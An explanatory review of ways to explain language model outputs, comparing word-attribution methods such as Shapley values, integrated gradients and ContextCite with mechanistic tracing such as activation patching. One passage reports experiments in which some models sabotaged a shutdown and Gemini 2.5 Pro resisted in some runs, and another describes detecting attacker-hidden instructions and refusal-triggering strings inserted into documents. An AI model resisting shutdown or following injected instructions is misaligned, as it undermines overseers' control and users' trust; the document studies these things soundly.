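# Explaining a language model's answer by its input words or by its internal computation

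## Two ways to explain why a model gave an answer

Researchers explain why a language model gave a particular answer in two main ways. Input attribution gives each word of the prompt a word score, a number meant to express how much that word mattered to the answer. A mechanistic account describes the steps inside the model that led from the prompt to the answer, and researchers test it by changing those steps and measuring the effect on the output.

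Most word scores come from changing the input and measuring the effect, which is a crude causal experiment. It is therefore misleading to contrast the two kinds of explanation, as is common, by saying that word scores show correlations while the mechanism shows causes. Explaining what word scores do leave out requires a rough picture of how a language model works.

### From prompt to answer

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use an example in which a model is given "A report about the Impressionists" and continues with "has". The puzzle is why it doesn't continue with "have", since the nearest noun is plural.

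The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called its embedding. Training set these numbers, and a token starts with the same list whatever text surrounds it. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads and a feed-forward block add to the list at each position. An attention head brings in information from earlier in the text. It computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, multiplies the list at each of these positions by its weight and by a matrix learned in training, and adds the total to the list at the current position. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately and adds its own result. Only attention can therefore carry information from the singular "report" to the end of the phrase, where the model has to produce the next word.

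After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs, and either kind of explanation usually covers just one of them.

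Anyone who has the model's files can read every intermediate number, but the numbers come without labels. Because the components only add to a running total, Ferrando and colleagues can write a token's logit as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding (ignoring a rescaling step). The sum shows how much each part contributed directly to "has", but not why a part produced its output, which depends on earlier parts and ultimately on the input words.

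### Three questions in one "why"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" could want any of three things.

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may be asking about correlation, meaning which words tend to go with which answers across many prompts. A researcher could collect thousands of prompts and replies and find that "Dallas" often precedes "Austin". "Houston" and "rodeo" may often precede it too, because texts about Texas contain all these words. Such a pattern may be good enough to predict answers, but it doesn't show which of these words the model responds to. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) attributes this problem to confounders, inputs that influence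 both the other inputs and the output, and concludes that methods based only on correlation cannot assign responsibility for an output.

Or they could be asking about an intervention on the input: would this answer change if someone altered this word? Here the researcher edits the prompt, runs the model again and compares. The simplest version removes one word at a time. If ℓ(x) is the logit of "Austin" given the full prompt x, and x∖i is the same prompt with word i taken out, the leave-one-out score of word i is

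ℓ(x) − ℓ(x∖i).

Removing a word requires replacing it with a baseline, such as a blank, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal.

The question can also be about mechanism, meaning which internal steps led from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step at which the model represents "Texas", and they were able to manipulate it. Because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, even an accurate table of scores for the prompt's words can't include this step.

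Correlation and intervention are easy to confuse, even within a single formula. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a toy case with two inputs that are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The program returns the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average, and the task is to divide that extra 1/2 between the inputs. Shapley values do this by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect across those orders.

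The score then depends on what "revealing" an input means. If it means *observing* that the second input is 1, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, because the first input must then also be 1. Averaging over the two orders then gives the second input a score of 1/4, even though the program never uses it. If revealing means *setting* the second input to 1 while the first varies as usual, the expected output stays at 1/2 and the score is 0. Janzing and colleagues argue for setting, against the theoretical justification that came with SHAP, a software package for computing such scores. They are surely right if the goal is to know what the program does.

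### Word scores as experiments

Describing word scores as only correlations between input and output would understate them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish research on mechanisms from work that relies only on such correlations. Ferrando and colleagues, however, directly connect the methods that delete or disturb input words to the causal interventions that other researchers make on a model's internals. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) classes occlusion (another name for the leave-one-out score), removal-based Shapley methods and LIME as methods that construct interventions.

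LIME hides many random subsets of the input words and uses regression to fit a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) objects to regression-based methods because regression mainly maps correlations. That is generally true, but LIME removes the usual source of confounding by choosing at random which words to hide, so the patterns of English prose don't determine which words are missing together.

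Papers disagree about whether gradients measure causal effects. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a word's embedding changes very slightly. *Neural Network Attributions* says that a gradient, like removing an input, captures the causal effect of one input while the others stay at their actual values. It warns that interactions between inputs can then hide how much one of them matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, says that most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, measure association and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose.

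The two may refer to different effects. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the properties of a thing in the world from the values someone enters into a program. If a patient lost weight, her blood pressure might fall too, so predicting what a medical model would then output requires assumptions about patients. No such assumptions are needed to find the output when someone changes only the number in the weight field. A prompt consists entirely of input, so a researcher can change one word and leave the rest as it was. It therefore seems safe to interpret a removal score causally for a language model, as long as it is taken as the effect of that particular edit with that particular baseline. A gradient also gives the effect of an edit, but the edit is a tiny change to a list of numbers, and the changed list usually doesn't correspond to any word.

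### What editing the prompt leaves open

Two models could give the same output for every possible prompt but compute it differently. For example, one could go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" using a table with an entry for each city, while the other first works out the state and then looks up its capital. Every edit to the prompt has the same effect on both models, so all their leave-one-out scores agree. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual input. That path runs through embeddings that belong to no word, so these scores are certain to agree only if the two models also match on such in-between inputs. Janzing and colleagues call the property that models matching on every input receive the same scores "implementation invariance", and list it among the advantages of integrated gradients. It is an advantage for studying how outputs depend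 on inputs, but it also means that the scores cannot show which mechanism a model uses.

To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to change an internal value and see whether the answer changes. For instance, they can replace the value that represents Texas with the corresponding value from a prompt about California, a technique called activation patching. The model with the table has no value representing Texas to replace.

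This gap matters in practice. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown when they were notified of it partway through a series of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the prompt. When the prompt warned of a possible shutdown and instructed the model to allow it, the model complied at once in 84% of runs. When the prompt also stated that this instruction took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, the model did so in every run.

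The wording clearly changed the behaviour, but it is less clear why. The researchers attribute the earlier resistance to ambiguous instructions and think a survival drive is a less likely explanation. One commenter on the post thought it more likely that the model does infer that staying switched on is useful, but that this doesn't outweigh an explicit order. Both explanations concern what happens between prompt and answer, and both predict the 100% result, so this edit could not favour either one, though further edits to the prompt might.

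Looking inside the model does not automatically reveal a mechanism either. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is singular, from the numbers in a model's layers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property. The probe's accuracy shows only that the internal numbers correlate with the label. Research called "mechanistic interpretability" does not always look for causal mechanisms. Wiegreffe (2024) distinguishes four uses of the term, ranging from the study of causal mechanisms implemented by a model's components to any research on interpreting AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor a strict definition, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

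Evidence from a model's inputs and outputs can also help explain its mechanism. Williams and colleagues think the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic work is misleading, because the pattern of a model's failures on unusual inputs can reveal the algorithm behind them, and researchers can't use an internal part to explain an answer until they have shown its effect on the output. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare word scores to behaviourist psychology, which studied only stimulus and response, but they too call the two approaches complementary.

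The word "feature" can cause confusion because the two literatures use it differently. In work on input attribution, a feature is an input variable, which for a language model means a word, and "feature attribution" means scoring those words. In the mechanistic literature, features are inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues use the term for the basic unit of information encoded in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Williams and colleagues note that even in this internal sense, the word can refer either to what carries the information, such as a direction in the space of activations, or to what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. So "the feature *Texas* contributed to the answer" could mean that the prompt contained the word, or that the model computed a representation of the state even though the word never appeared. "Internal feature" is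 a safer name for such a representation.

### Convincing and correct

Any of these explanations can persuade a reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

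In their example, a made-up system highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions. The highlights are useful even though they are unrelated to which words the model relied on.

Neither users' approval of an explanation nor their success with it can therefore establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the test because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also require a claim that a model is interpretable by design to pass the same tests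 as any other.

They were just as critical of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Because an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. They left open how to measure this. Madsen and colleagues have since proposed two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of intervention. Otherwise, a prompt with words removed may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

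These are different standards. A leave-one-out score could meet both of Madsen and colleagues' conditions without describing the process that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted an explanation to reflect. Some of the disagreement over which explanations to trust arises because "faithful" does not always mean faithful to the same thing.

### Four positions

The main positions on which explanations to trust are these:

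- Word scores are trustworthy when the method behind them satisfies certain mathematical conditions, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017, and Lundberg and Lee, who built SHAP on Shapley values in the same year.
- Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic hold that an explanation should trace the model's internal steps, with experiments on those steps to check the result.
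- The interpretability team behind Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* starts with the simplest methods available, and counts it as a test of understanding whether researchers can find a minimal change to the prompt that alters the behaviour as predicted.
- Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that no method applied after the fact can guarantee a valid explanation of a model whose training never provided for one, and that developers should therefore build attribution into the training itself.

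## The case for scoring words

The main argument for word scores is that users can read and change the text being scored. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked Phi-3-mini, a small language model, to summarise Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted a string of characters meant to make it refuse. The model refused to summarise the article on Tupper Lake, in New York, but a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire in front of the United Nations building scored higher than the string and everything else in the article. The model refused even without the string. A user who knows nothing about neural networks could act on that score by deleting the sentence and trying again.

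Word scores can also be computed for any output. A researcher can score a prompt's words to explain a refusal, a translation or one odd word in a summary, without first guessing how the model produced it. Methods that only remove or replace text don't need access to the model's internals, but most need the probability that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, which a company selling access to a model may not disclose.

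One worry is that the many ways to compute such scores can disagree. Supporters reply that a few conditions, called axioms, rule out most of the arbitrary choices. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed two axioms that they thought every method must meet, found that most existing methods failed one of them, and designed integrated gradients to meet both. Applying the methods to a very short text makes it easier to judge how many of the arbitrary choices the axioms rule out.

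### Removing words

The cheapest word score ignores the model's computation altogether. Given many reviews labelled positive or negative, a word w can have the score

log [ P(positive | w) / P(positive) ],

which compares the share of positive reviews among those containing w with the share among all reviews. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but only a fifth of those containing "bad". Then "bad" scores log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.9. It gets this score in every review, including one that reads "not bad". The formula also works with a model's answers in place of human labels, but it still can't explain a particular answer.

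The other methods do that by examining how the output depends on this particular input. Suppose a model rates how positive a review is. For the review "not bad", it gives 0 when both words are hidden, −1 when only "not" is shown, −2 when only "bad" is shown, and +1 when both are shown.

With leave-one-out, hiding "not" lowers the rating from +1 to −2, so "not" scores 3. Hiding "bad" lowers it from +1 to −1, so "bad" scores 2. The method needs one extra run of the model per word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a variant called ReAGent that replaces each word with plausible alternatives so that the edited text is more natural.

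Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the words are the players. If "not" joins first, it changes the rating from 0 to −1, and "bad" then raises it by 2. If "bad" joins first, it lowers the rating by 2, and "not" then raises it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 for "not" and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for "bad", so the scores are (1, 0). For n words, the general formula is

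φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A text of thirty words has about a billion subsets, so in practice software has to estimate the values from a sample.

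### Following the gradient

Gradient methods do need access to the model's internals, because they work on the words' embeddings. To use a gradient on the invented model, let a and b stand for how far "not" and "bad" are present, from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible, and let the rating be

F(a, b) = −a − 2b + 4ab.

This function matches all four ratings above. Its gradient with respect to a is −1 + 4b, and with respect to b it is −2 + 4a. For the full review, where a and b are both 1, the gradients are 3 and 2, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

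In a real language model, each word enters as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to turn this gradient into a single score. One takes the gradient's overall size, ‖∇f(x)‖, which measures how sensitive the output is to the word. The other, called gradient × input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds up the results.

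They also describe a contrastive version that uses the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. With the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", the scores measure how sensitive the choice between "has" and "have" is to each word. Using the difference helps because it cancels influences that affect both logits equally, such as whether a verb fits at that point.

A gradient takes little computation, but it can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

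Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging along the path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying this average by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. For "not bad", the path starts with both words hidden and increases a and b together. When both equal t, the gradients are −1 + 4t and −2 + 4t, and their averages over the path are 1 and 0. Integrated gradients therefore give (1, 0), the same as the Shapley values.

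In practice a program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact integral, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They also used the method to find faults in models. Scores for a model that classified questions showed that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the network's design.

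For text, they recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real word has a zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero can reasonably stand in for one. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Its notes also describe a 2024 variant that follows a curved path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

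### Why the scores differ

Leave-one-out gives "bad" a score of 2 and the Shapley value gives it 0, although both use the same four ratings. Neither calculation is wrong. Leave-one-out and the gradient measure what would happen to the rating if one word changed and the other stayed. By this measure both words are important, because the rating is much worse when either appears without the other. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the total difference between the ratings of the full review and a blank one, which is 1. Combining the two words adds 4 to the rating beyond their separate effects, and both methods give half of this to each word, so "not" scores −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" scores −2 + 2 = 0.

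Someone deciding which word to edit needs (3, 2). If they relied on (1, 0), they might think deleting "bad" would have no effect, when it would turn a positive rating negative. But (3, 2) is unsuitable for dividing the rating between the words, because the scores add up to 5 rather than to the rating.

Each pair matches partly because the example is simple. The gradient equals the leave-one-out score here because F changes at a constant rate when only one of a and b varies. A language model need not behave this way, so its response to a tiny change in a word's embedding may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole word.

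### What the axioms settle

It would be natural to choose between methods by experiment, for example by deleting the highest-scoring parts of an input and checking whether the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues considered such tests but thought none of them could separate three possible causes of a bad result: the model might be behaving badly, the method might be, or the deletion might have produced an input unlike anything in training. They therefore turned to conditions that a method should satisfy whatever the model:

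- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and produce different outputs, that variable gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output minus the output at the baseline.
- Dummy: a variable that never affects the output gets a score of 0.
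- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

They call sensitivity and implementation invariance fundamental. The plain gradient fails the sensitivity condition, as the flat function shows. Integrated gradients satisfy all six.

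The mathematics comes from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman that only "path methods" satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity together. A path method adds up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only route that always preserves symmetry.

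Sundararajan and colleagues note that Shapley values also meet the conditions if a method may average over several paths, so integrated gradients are not the only acceptable choice. The two methods can disagree, for example on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it all the credit and the scores are (1, 0). Shapley values give 1/2 to each, because whichever input increases last raises the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

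Their remaining objections to Shapley values are practical. Adding the inputs in even a single order requires as many runs of the model as there are inputs, and many of those runs use mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike the training data. The second objection also applies to integrated gradients when the input is text, since most points on the path from the baseline to the input do not correspond to words.

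Leave-one-out satisfies every condition on this list except completeness. The axiomatic case against it therefore depends on whether the scores need to add up. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness is desirable when the output matters as a number, such as when a model sets insurance premiums. It's less clear why someone looking for the sentence that caused a refusal should require it.

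The axioms rule out some defects, such as giving no credit to the only input that changed. But they don't determine the baseline, and they leave a choice between methods that can disagree. They also don't guarantee that the scores are informative about the model's behaviour on other inputs, which is the subject of later impossibility theorems. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic of the network. For example, "not bad" gets a positive rating only because its two words interact.

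### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output by working backwards through the network. It starts with the output value, called relevance, and passes it from each layer to the one before until it reaches the words. If a unit computed its value z by adding contributions z₁, z₂ and so on, the basic rule passes back

Rᵢ = (zᵢ / z) × R,

where R is the unit's own relevance. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the rules keep the total constant from layer to layer. Transformers need extra rules because attention multiplies computed quantities together, and a rule for sums doesn't determine how two factors should share a product. AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, is a version of the method for transformers.

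The invented review shows how this works and why supporters of the axioms object to it. In this example, the two factors of a product share its relevance equally. If the network computes −a, −2b and 4ab separately and adds them, these terms are −1, −2 and 4 for the full review. Each word gets half of the 4, so "not" scores 1 and "bad" scores 0. A second network could compute the same function as a × (4b − 1) − 2b. The product is then 3, so "not" and the bracket get 1.5 each. The bracket passes 2 to "bad" and −0.5 to the constant −1. The last term adds −2 to "bad", which brings its score to 0. The two networks would rate every review identically, but "not" scores 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

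Sundararajan and colleagues present a similar pair of networks, for which relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, give different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also classifies both methods as failing implementation invariance and SHAP as satisfying it. Failing it is a defect in a method for dividing credit among inputs. A researcher interested in the mechanism might prefer scores that change with it, although the change from 1 to 1.5 would not show how the two networks differ.

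### Hiding words at random

For each version of the text in which LIME hides some words, let v be a list with a 1 for every visible word and a 0 for every hidden one, and let f(v) be the model's output. LIME fits its weighted sum, with word scores w and a constant c, by minimising

Σ_v π(v) × [ f(v) − c − w·v ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The first part measures how badly the weighted sum fits, and π(v) makes versions close to the original text count more. The second part is a penalty, known as LASSO, that pushes most scores to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few words.

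The user chooses how much more the nearby versions count, and this choice affects the scores. For "not bad", ignoring the penalty, the best fit gives (1, 0) if all four versions count equally, which matches the Shapley values. As the weight on the blank review shrinks towards zero, the scores move to (3, 2), which matches the leave-one-out scores. LIME's scores can also fall between the two.

SHAP includes a method, Kernel SHAP, that removes this freedom. Lundberg and Lee showed that the fit produces Shapley values if a version with k of d words visible has the weight

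π(v) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite when no words or all words are visible, so the weighted sum must match the model exactly in those two cases. For "not bad", this forces the constant to be 0 and the scores to add up to 1. The scores that then come closest to the remaining ratings, −1 and −2, are (1, 0).

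However, no weighted sum fits the invented model well. If the fit weights all four versions of the review equally, the sum predicts −1 for the blank review, 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "not bad", and each prediction is wrong by 1. The scores (1, 0) don't show these errors, so a user can find them only by comparing the predictions with the model's outputs, preferably on versions that the fit didn't use.

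### Scoring passages with ContextCite

ContextCite applies this approach to whole sentences in documents that a user or search tool gives a model, to find the ones that led the model to generate a particular statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution and contrast it with corroborative attribution, which finds sentences that support the statement. If the model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, the sentence contributed to the statement without supporting it.

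The method splits the documents into sentences and makes shortened versions, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. The model computes the probability p of the original statement given each version. Because it evaluates the same statement each time instead of writing a new answer, the outputs are directly comparable. The method converts each probability to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a weighted sum better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a weighted sum to these values with the same penalty as LIME, but counts all versions equally.

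The penalty works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. The difference is larger for longer texts, such as the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the test sets, which averaged about 166 sentences and had as many as 872.

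To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed new random sets of sentences and added up the scores of those that remained. They then checked whether these sums ranked the shortened texts in the same order as the probabilities the model gave the statement. In a second test, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. They used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention weights and a measure of text similarity. It also beat the other methods in a smaller test on the much larger Llama-3-70B.

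Both tests measure the effects of removing sentences. ContextCite fits its scores to those effects, while most of its competitors do not. The results are good evidence that its scores predict the effects of removal, but they don't show that removal is the right way to define importance. The comparison with Kernel SHAP has the same limitation. ContextCite found sentences whose removal had a larger effect, especially when the number of runs was small, but Shapley values are not designed to maximise that effect.

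When the method scored individual words on a reading-comprehension dataset, it still matched or beat the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of new removals less accurately than they did for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad". The best evidence for this way of scoring words therefore comes from using it on larger units, such as sentences.

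Sentences can interact too. If several contain the same fact, removing one changes nothing, because the model can still read the fact in the others. Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. And if an answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age may depend on the context only through the birth year the model has already written, which raises the problem of attribution through written reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few removals to check the fit before trusting the scores for a particular answer.

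Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried three uses for the scores. First, they asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers were correct, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. It separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better when given only the top-scoring sentences than when given the whole context. Its answers also improved when it answered again from only those sentences. They think a model sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it because of irrelevant text nearby.

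The third use was to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. ContextCite gave the hidden text the top score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of attacks in a set of 20 written by hand and 85% in a set of 22 that used computer-optimised strings. The figure in the paper's main text, more than 95%, is true only of the attacks on Llama.

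### Cheaper scores and better citations

ContextCite's main practical drawback is that an attribution using 32 removals takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which reduces this computation by learning to predict the effects of removals from the model's attention weights. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything by themselves, but attention heads differ a great deal in which words they attend to. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a player's field goals, one head gave high weight to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the text, while others attended to apparently unrelated words.

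AT2 gives each head its own coefficient θ and scores a passage s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(s),

where Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h pays to the passage, averaged over the words of the answer. Learning the coefficients took 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of a single run. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from a separate fit for each answer with many removals, even for a model on which a plain average of attention weights did badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task in question.

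AT2 gives up one of the advantages of removal methods, because it needs access to the model's internals. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) relies on those internals even more. It starts with a circuit, a set of internal components that carry out the task, and gets its input score from a single attention head in that circuit, which it uses to trace answers to a span of the text.

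Some models write citations alongside their answers, and removals can help to check those too. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test a citation in two ways. If the model relied on the cited sentences E for a statement r, removing them from the context C should make the statement less likely. If the sentences are enough by themselves, the statement should remain likely when they are all that is left. Adding the two measures gives

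[ log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E) ] + [ log p(r | E) − log p(r | C) ] = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E).

SelfCite samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one for which this difference is largest. It can also train the model to prefer such citations. This training needed a safeguard because the model otherwise learned to cite more text rather than better text.

Chuang and colleagues measured quality with a citation F1 score out of 100, which combines how fully the cited text supports the statement with how much of the cited text is relevant. A model already trained to cite scored 73.8. Choosing the best of its samples raised the score to 77.5, and training it further and then choosing the best sample raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256.

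That comparison favors SelfCite because its starting model had already learned from a large set of example citations. When Chuang and colleagues replaced these with citations generated by ContextCite, the final score was 71.5, much closer to ContextCite's own. The judge, GPT-4o, also assessed whether the cited text *supported* each statement, whereas ContextCite looks for the text that *caused* it. These can differ even when an answer is correct. If a model has already learned a fact in training, removing a passage that states it may hardly change the answer. The passage then gets a low score, although it would be a good citation for a reader checking the fact.

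## The case for tracing the internal computation

ContextCite can show that a sentence led a model to an answer, but not how the model used it. The model may have copied the answer from the sentence, inferred it from what the sentence stated, or used a name in it to recall something from training. The sentence can get the same score in all three cases. Lindsey and colleagues want explanations that distinguish such cases. A list of important words leaves out what the model did with them, which only the intermediate steps can show.

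For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "36+59=" with 95. Word scores would show that both numbers matter, but not whether the model remembered this sum, added the digits and carried the one, or used another method. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that it used another method, which combined several internal paths. One path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Other paths estimated the sum's size, and one group of internal features represented a total of about 92. Together these paths favoured 95.

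When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, when by the same reasoning it should have produced 92, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers. It matters whether the model has memorised sums or learned a method for adding, because a model that has only memorised sums will fail on any sum it hasn't seen.

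Asking the model how it got its answer may not help. Anthropic points out that people can't describe how their own brains work either. On Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, because in both cases the mechanisms emerged without anyone designing them. Engineers therefore can't look up how a language model is meant to work, as they can with an ordinary program.

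### Activation patching

Activation patching tests an internal step by copying a value from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the experiment with a pair of prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris". Save the activations.
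2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and let h be the activation at the chosen layer and position. The effect of the patch is

effect = D(target, with h set to h(source)) − D(target).

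Suppose D is −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 5 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, a difference of 9. If the patch raises D from −4 to 3, the effect is 7, so this one activation carries most of the information that separates the two prompts.

A single patch can be uninformative. If a researcher overwrites the whole list of numbers at the final position after the last layer, the answer always becomes "Paris", because the model computes its logits from that list alone. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, often using gradients to estimate the effects with less computation. If patching at the landmark's name changes the answer only in early layers, and patching at the final position changes it only in later ones, attention has probably moved the information from the name to the final position in between.

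If copying an activation into the model's run on the target prompt produces "Paris", *PatchLens* concludes that the activation was sufficient for that answer in that prompt. Researchers can also test whether a part of the model is necessary by disrupting it and checking whether the original behaviour weakens. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does this by measuring how much an intervention lowers the probability of words that fit one reading of an idiom. An unchanged output is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, but it could also mean that the model has a second copy of the information or a backup component.

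### A circuit in GPT-2 small

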